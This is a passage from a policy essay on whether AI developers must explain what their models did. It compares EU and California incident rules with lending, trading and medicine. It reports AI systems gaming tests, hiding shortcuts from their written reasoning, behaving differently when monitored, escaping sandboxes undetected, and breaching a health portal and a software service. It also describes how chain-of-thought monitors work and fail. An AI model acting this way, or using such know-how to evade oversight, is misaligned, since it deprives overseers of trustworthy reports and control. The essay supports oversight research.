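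The limits in the table are looser than those in trading. Under the EU code, a developer defines measurable tiers of risk, mostly based on what a model can do, and adds a safety margin. It may release the model only if the risks are acceptable under those criteria. Brokers also choose their own limits, but a computer can check an order against them almost instantly. Deciding whether a model has reached a tier takes weeks of testing and considerable judgment, and the people who decide work for the company that wants to release the model.

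### Whether anyone has to explain what a model did

Most of the explanation that the EU code requires is about the developer's decisions and intentions. The developer's report on each model must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must also describe how it intends the model to behave, including which principles the model should follow and which requests it should refuse. Selbst and Barocas recommended this kind of process documentation. It can show that a developer released a model for bad reasons, but not why the model did something the developer never intended.

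The root cause analysis comes closer to requiring an explanation. After a serious incident, the developer must describe the outputs that led to it and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. If a user asks an agent to collect public statistics and it enters a private database, the developer can establish from its logs what the user asked for, which tools the agent had and why no alarm went off. Investigators of the trading failures found these kinds of facts most useful.

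The code's wording is broad enough to cover why the agent went into the database instead of stopping, but developers only have to report "to the best of their knowledge", so a company can truthfully reply that it doesn't know. The code prescribes no method for analyzing the cause. The developer can also leave the analysis out of the first report and supply it up to 60 days after the incident is resolved.

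California requires even less. An incident report there must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it need not give a cause.

None of these rules entitles the people a model affects to an explanation. They have to rely on the law that governs the model's particular use. A bank that refused a loan with a frontier model's help would still have to give the applicant the principal reasons for the refusal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), even though the supervisors' new model-risk guidance excludes generative AI.

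### Written reasoning as evidence

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, also called chain of thought, while they work towards an answer. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might write that the program is too hard to fix and that it could edit the tests instead. A person or a second model reading this could stop the agent before it acted. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to have one frontier model review another's actions and reasoning.

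A model's chain of thought has an advantage over the post-hoc explanations that lenders use. The model writes this text before it answers and often needs it to reach the answer, so the text is part of the process it describes. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that this evidence is imperfect and may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

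Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model needs to write down its thinking on hard tasks and does not tailor the text to its readers. Both conditions have weakened during 2026.

AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about six minutes. These figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of other tasks. Still, a model that can solve problems this hard without written working could do a lot of reasoning that nobody can read.

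Ordinary progress in AI seems to be one cause. Developers first train a base model to predict text, and they measure its success by perplexity. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that lower perplexity improved models' ability to reason without writing, as did some changes in their architecture. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and at one in two the perplexity is 2. The researchers concluded that written reasoning will become a less useful guide as models become more intelligent.

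*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of the link and calls on every frontier lab to publish its own figures. Publishing them would take little effort and would be useful. Developers lower perplexity to make their models more capable, and in doing so they can unintentionally lose written reasoning as evidence.

The second condition held up better at first. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how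 often they leave things out unprompted. Wang and colleagues found that later stages of training can increase this control, but they call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do.

### What happens without the reasoning

AISI also measured how well a monitor performs when it sees only a model's actions. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

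The 45% figure covers only the runs in which the model tried to escape, and it refused in 64% of runs. Across all runs, it escaped undetected about 16% of the time. An earlier model that never refused could have had a similar overall rate with a much lower success rate per attempt, so the comparison is better evidence about the monitor than about how dangerous each model is. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

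*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the full study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, as AISI had predicted in May, but faster than it had expected.

In October, Google reported a different problem in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working much better than it was. Google used the accident to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

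This is a serious warning for anyone drafting an explanation duty. If a regulator fined developers whenever a model's reasoning mentioned something improper, the developers would have a motive to train the model not to mention it, and the improper behaviour might continue. A loan officer who had to write down a reason in 1977 could also write a false one, but banks didn't train loan officers on which reasons had gone unpunished, as a developer could train a model that runs in thousands of copies.

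The EU code deals fairly well with models whose reasoning becomes harder to read. Under the code, developers should report changes such as a "less legible" chain of thought to the AI Office, and let some outside evaluators read the reasoning. In September 2026 safety researchers thought that OpenAI's Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the code makes such a change reportable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 warning and has cautioned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

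However, the code only requires developers to report the loss and doesn't forbid it. Evaluators get to read the reasoning "if available". A developer could therefore release a model that writes down almost none of its thinking, tell the AI Office, and still comply with the code as long as it judged the risks acceptable.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find a model's reasons in its activations, the numbers it calculates internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used a second, more readable network to break the activations into features, each linked to a recognisable idea, and traced how the features influenced one another. When they replaced the group of features representing Texas with the equivalent group for California, the model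 answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

That is much stronger evidence than feature attribution gives a lender, because the researchers changed a step inside the model and predicted the result. The same study showed that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

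The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those were short questions, whereas an agent that works for several hours makes many thousands of small decisions. The method is also better at confirming a reason than at ruling one out. Researchers can show that the Texas features contributed to an answer, but parts of the calculation that their second network missed may have contributed too. A supervisor who wants to know that an agent did not intend to deceive anyone needs to rule out a reason.

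The model in that study is now old, and methods have advanced since. But in December 2026 AISI still judged that no other method could fully replace readable reasoning.

### Two incidents that took months to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

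In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police still objected to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it.

Set against deadlines of 2 to 15 days, these delays look like clear failures of incident reporting. But it is doubtful that either case had to be reported under the rules described here:

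| | Medicare portal | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach, within five days | Probably not, because the harm wasn't serious |
| California | Probably not, because nobody died or was injured | No |
| New York | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

California also requires reports of some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. None of the three rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. They require developers to report to the EU's AI Office and national authorities in Europe, or to state agencies in America, but not to warn the owner of a system their model broke into.

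The EU's deadlines also run from the day a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that finds out after two months can still report on time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that signatories must also look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, and give users a clear way to report them. These measures would help in some cases, but only after someone outside the company has noticed the incident.

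Outsiders sometimes notice incidents first. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several other incidents from 2026, including a May attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, which independent researchers discovered months later. The *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (The Future Society, 2026) finds that incidents are "detected too late" and that enforcement is largely absent.

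European guidance also covers frontier models less fully than other AI. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft on how to report serious incidents, covers high-risk systems such as credit scoring but not the separate duty on developers of the largest general-purpose models.

Small incidents matter most as warnings. An agent that enters a health portal and does no damage has shown that it can get in and that nobody was watching closely enough to stop it. Under the EU code, a developer may have to update its report on a model after a near miss, and data on near misses belong in the report of any serious incident they seem connected to. But the developer doesn't have to report a near miss on its own. American medical device law is stricter, since manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody.

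AISI's response to its own incident is a better example. In August the institute disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. None of these changes required AISI to understand why the agents had behaved as they did. Unlike an Australian minister dealing with an agent in California, AISI also had the authority to stop the tests.

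Finding out why an agent acted as it did still matters if the same model is running elsewhere. Written reasoning is often the best record of what an agent was trying to do, so its decline affects investigations as well as live monitoring. Without that reasoning, a root cause analysis might contain little more than a list of the agent's actions. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

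### The argument that wide use provides the evidence

A frontier model has far more users than a hospital's scanning software has patients. If a model carries out five million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, there are 50 failures a day, and a developer could detect a change in the rate within a week. A defender of outcome monitoring can argue that neither drugs nor credit models have ever produced evidence this quickly.

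The same person could add that explanation mandates would mostly produce paperwork. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is already more than 90 pages long. When ONC removed its labels for predictive tools in hospitals, it argued that clinicians rarely opened them. Developers that can't fully explain their models would probably respond to a mandate with general descriptions that satisfy lawyers but are of no use to engineers.

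This argument works well for common, visible failures. If a model starts deleting users' files or inventing legal cases, many people will complain at once, and the developer can fix the problem without knowing exactly what caused it. It is also a good argument against demanding a reason for every output, since most outputs are emails and snippets of code that nobody will dispute.

Monitoring is weaker where nobody recognises the failure. If agents carry out about 5 million tasks a day and 50 of them are bad, a monitor that catches 80% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags one good task in 1,000 will raise about 5,040 alerts, of which only 40 will be real. People then have to sort the alerts, and an agent's written reasoning can help them see quickly whether it was following instructions. Explanation and monitoring are therefore less separate here than in lending, because a developer that loses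 the reasoning also gets less out of its monitoring.

### Where the conditions for relying on results fail

Frontier models only partly meet the first of the six conditions for relying on results alone, because no single measure covers general use. A bank can count missed payments, but there is no equivalent measure for a model that helps one person write a novel and another run a chemical plant. Averaging results across both uses would hide a serious failure in one of them. Whether an output causes harm can also depend on what someone does with it weeks later, when the developer can't observe it.

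Some of the worst possible harms are rare or can't be undone, so a clean record is weak evidence that they won't happen. The EU code's list of serious incidents includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and cases in which a model copies itself out of the developer's systems. Once someone else has a copy, the developer can't recall it. Trading firms' kill switches work only on systems the firms still control.

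Developers also replace their models quickly. Under the code, they must normally update the report on one of their most capable models every six months if the model has changed. They can skip the update if a better model is due within a month. The exemption is sensible, but it means that a model may leave the market before anyone has written up half a year of experience with it. Some of that experience applies to the next version, but how much is uncertain, particularly for failures that depend on abilities the old model didn't have.

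Pre-release testing can fill part of the gap if models behave in tests as they do in use. AISI found that some models changed their behaviour depending on whether they were monitored. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly in them, so developers take the possibility seriously.

Clean test results are much less informative if a model behaves even modestly better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes no harmful action in 3,000 tests. If the tests resemble real use, the rule of three puts the rate of harm below about one in 1,000. But if the model recognised nine in ten of the tests and might have behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 count as evidence, and the limit rises to about one in 100. To choose between these figures, the tester has to know why the model behaved well, which the results alone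 don't show.

### What medicine and finance can lend

Several writers have proposed borrowing from the older fields. In *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop proposed FDA-style oversight of general-purpose AI, in which developers would have to prove safety and get approval at several stages. Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), arguing that approval rules applied without changes would suit frontier models badly because regulators would struggle to define the product, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies share in developing and using one model.

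The most practical of these problems is defining the product. A tablet has the same contents in every pharmacy, but one company may release an AI model as a chatbot while another gives the same model a web browser, a bank account and instructions to work overnight. A trial of the chatbot would provide little evidence about the agent. A medical device's intended use limits what counts as the product, but a model sold for general use has no such limits unless someone imposes them.

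London's comparison with aspirin also fails here, because aspirin works the same way inside and outside a trial. If a model can distinguish a trial from actual use, good trial results no longer guarantee good results in use.

Banking has contributed more to the actual rules. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) suggested that AI companies adopt a structure common in banks, in which business teams own their risks, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal auditors check both. The EU code divides responsibilities in a very similar way, and the executive who supports and monitors risk management may not also run research or products. But this structure works only if the risk function can understand what the business teams are doing. The FCA found that weak technical knowledge limited compliance staff even at firms whose algorithms were far simpler than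 frontier models.

Preset limits on trading transfer best to frontier models because they don't depend on anyone understanding what the system is doing. An agent that can't connect to outside networks can't breach a health portal, whatever led it to try. Developers can also require a person's approval before an agent spends money, sends a message to a public body or changes its own permissions.

The comparison is flawed because agents are harder to limit than trading programs. Every share order must go through a broker and includes a size and price. An agent's harmful action may look like an ordinary web request, and the agent can take many routes to the same result. A limit strict enough to block them all would also block much of the work people want agents to do. Trading programs also don't look for ways around their limits, whereas some models AISI tested found a way around theirs when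 told to escape.
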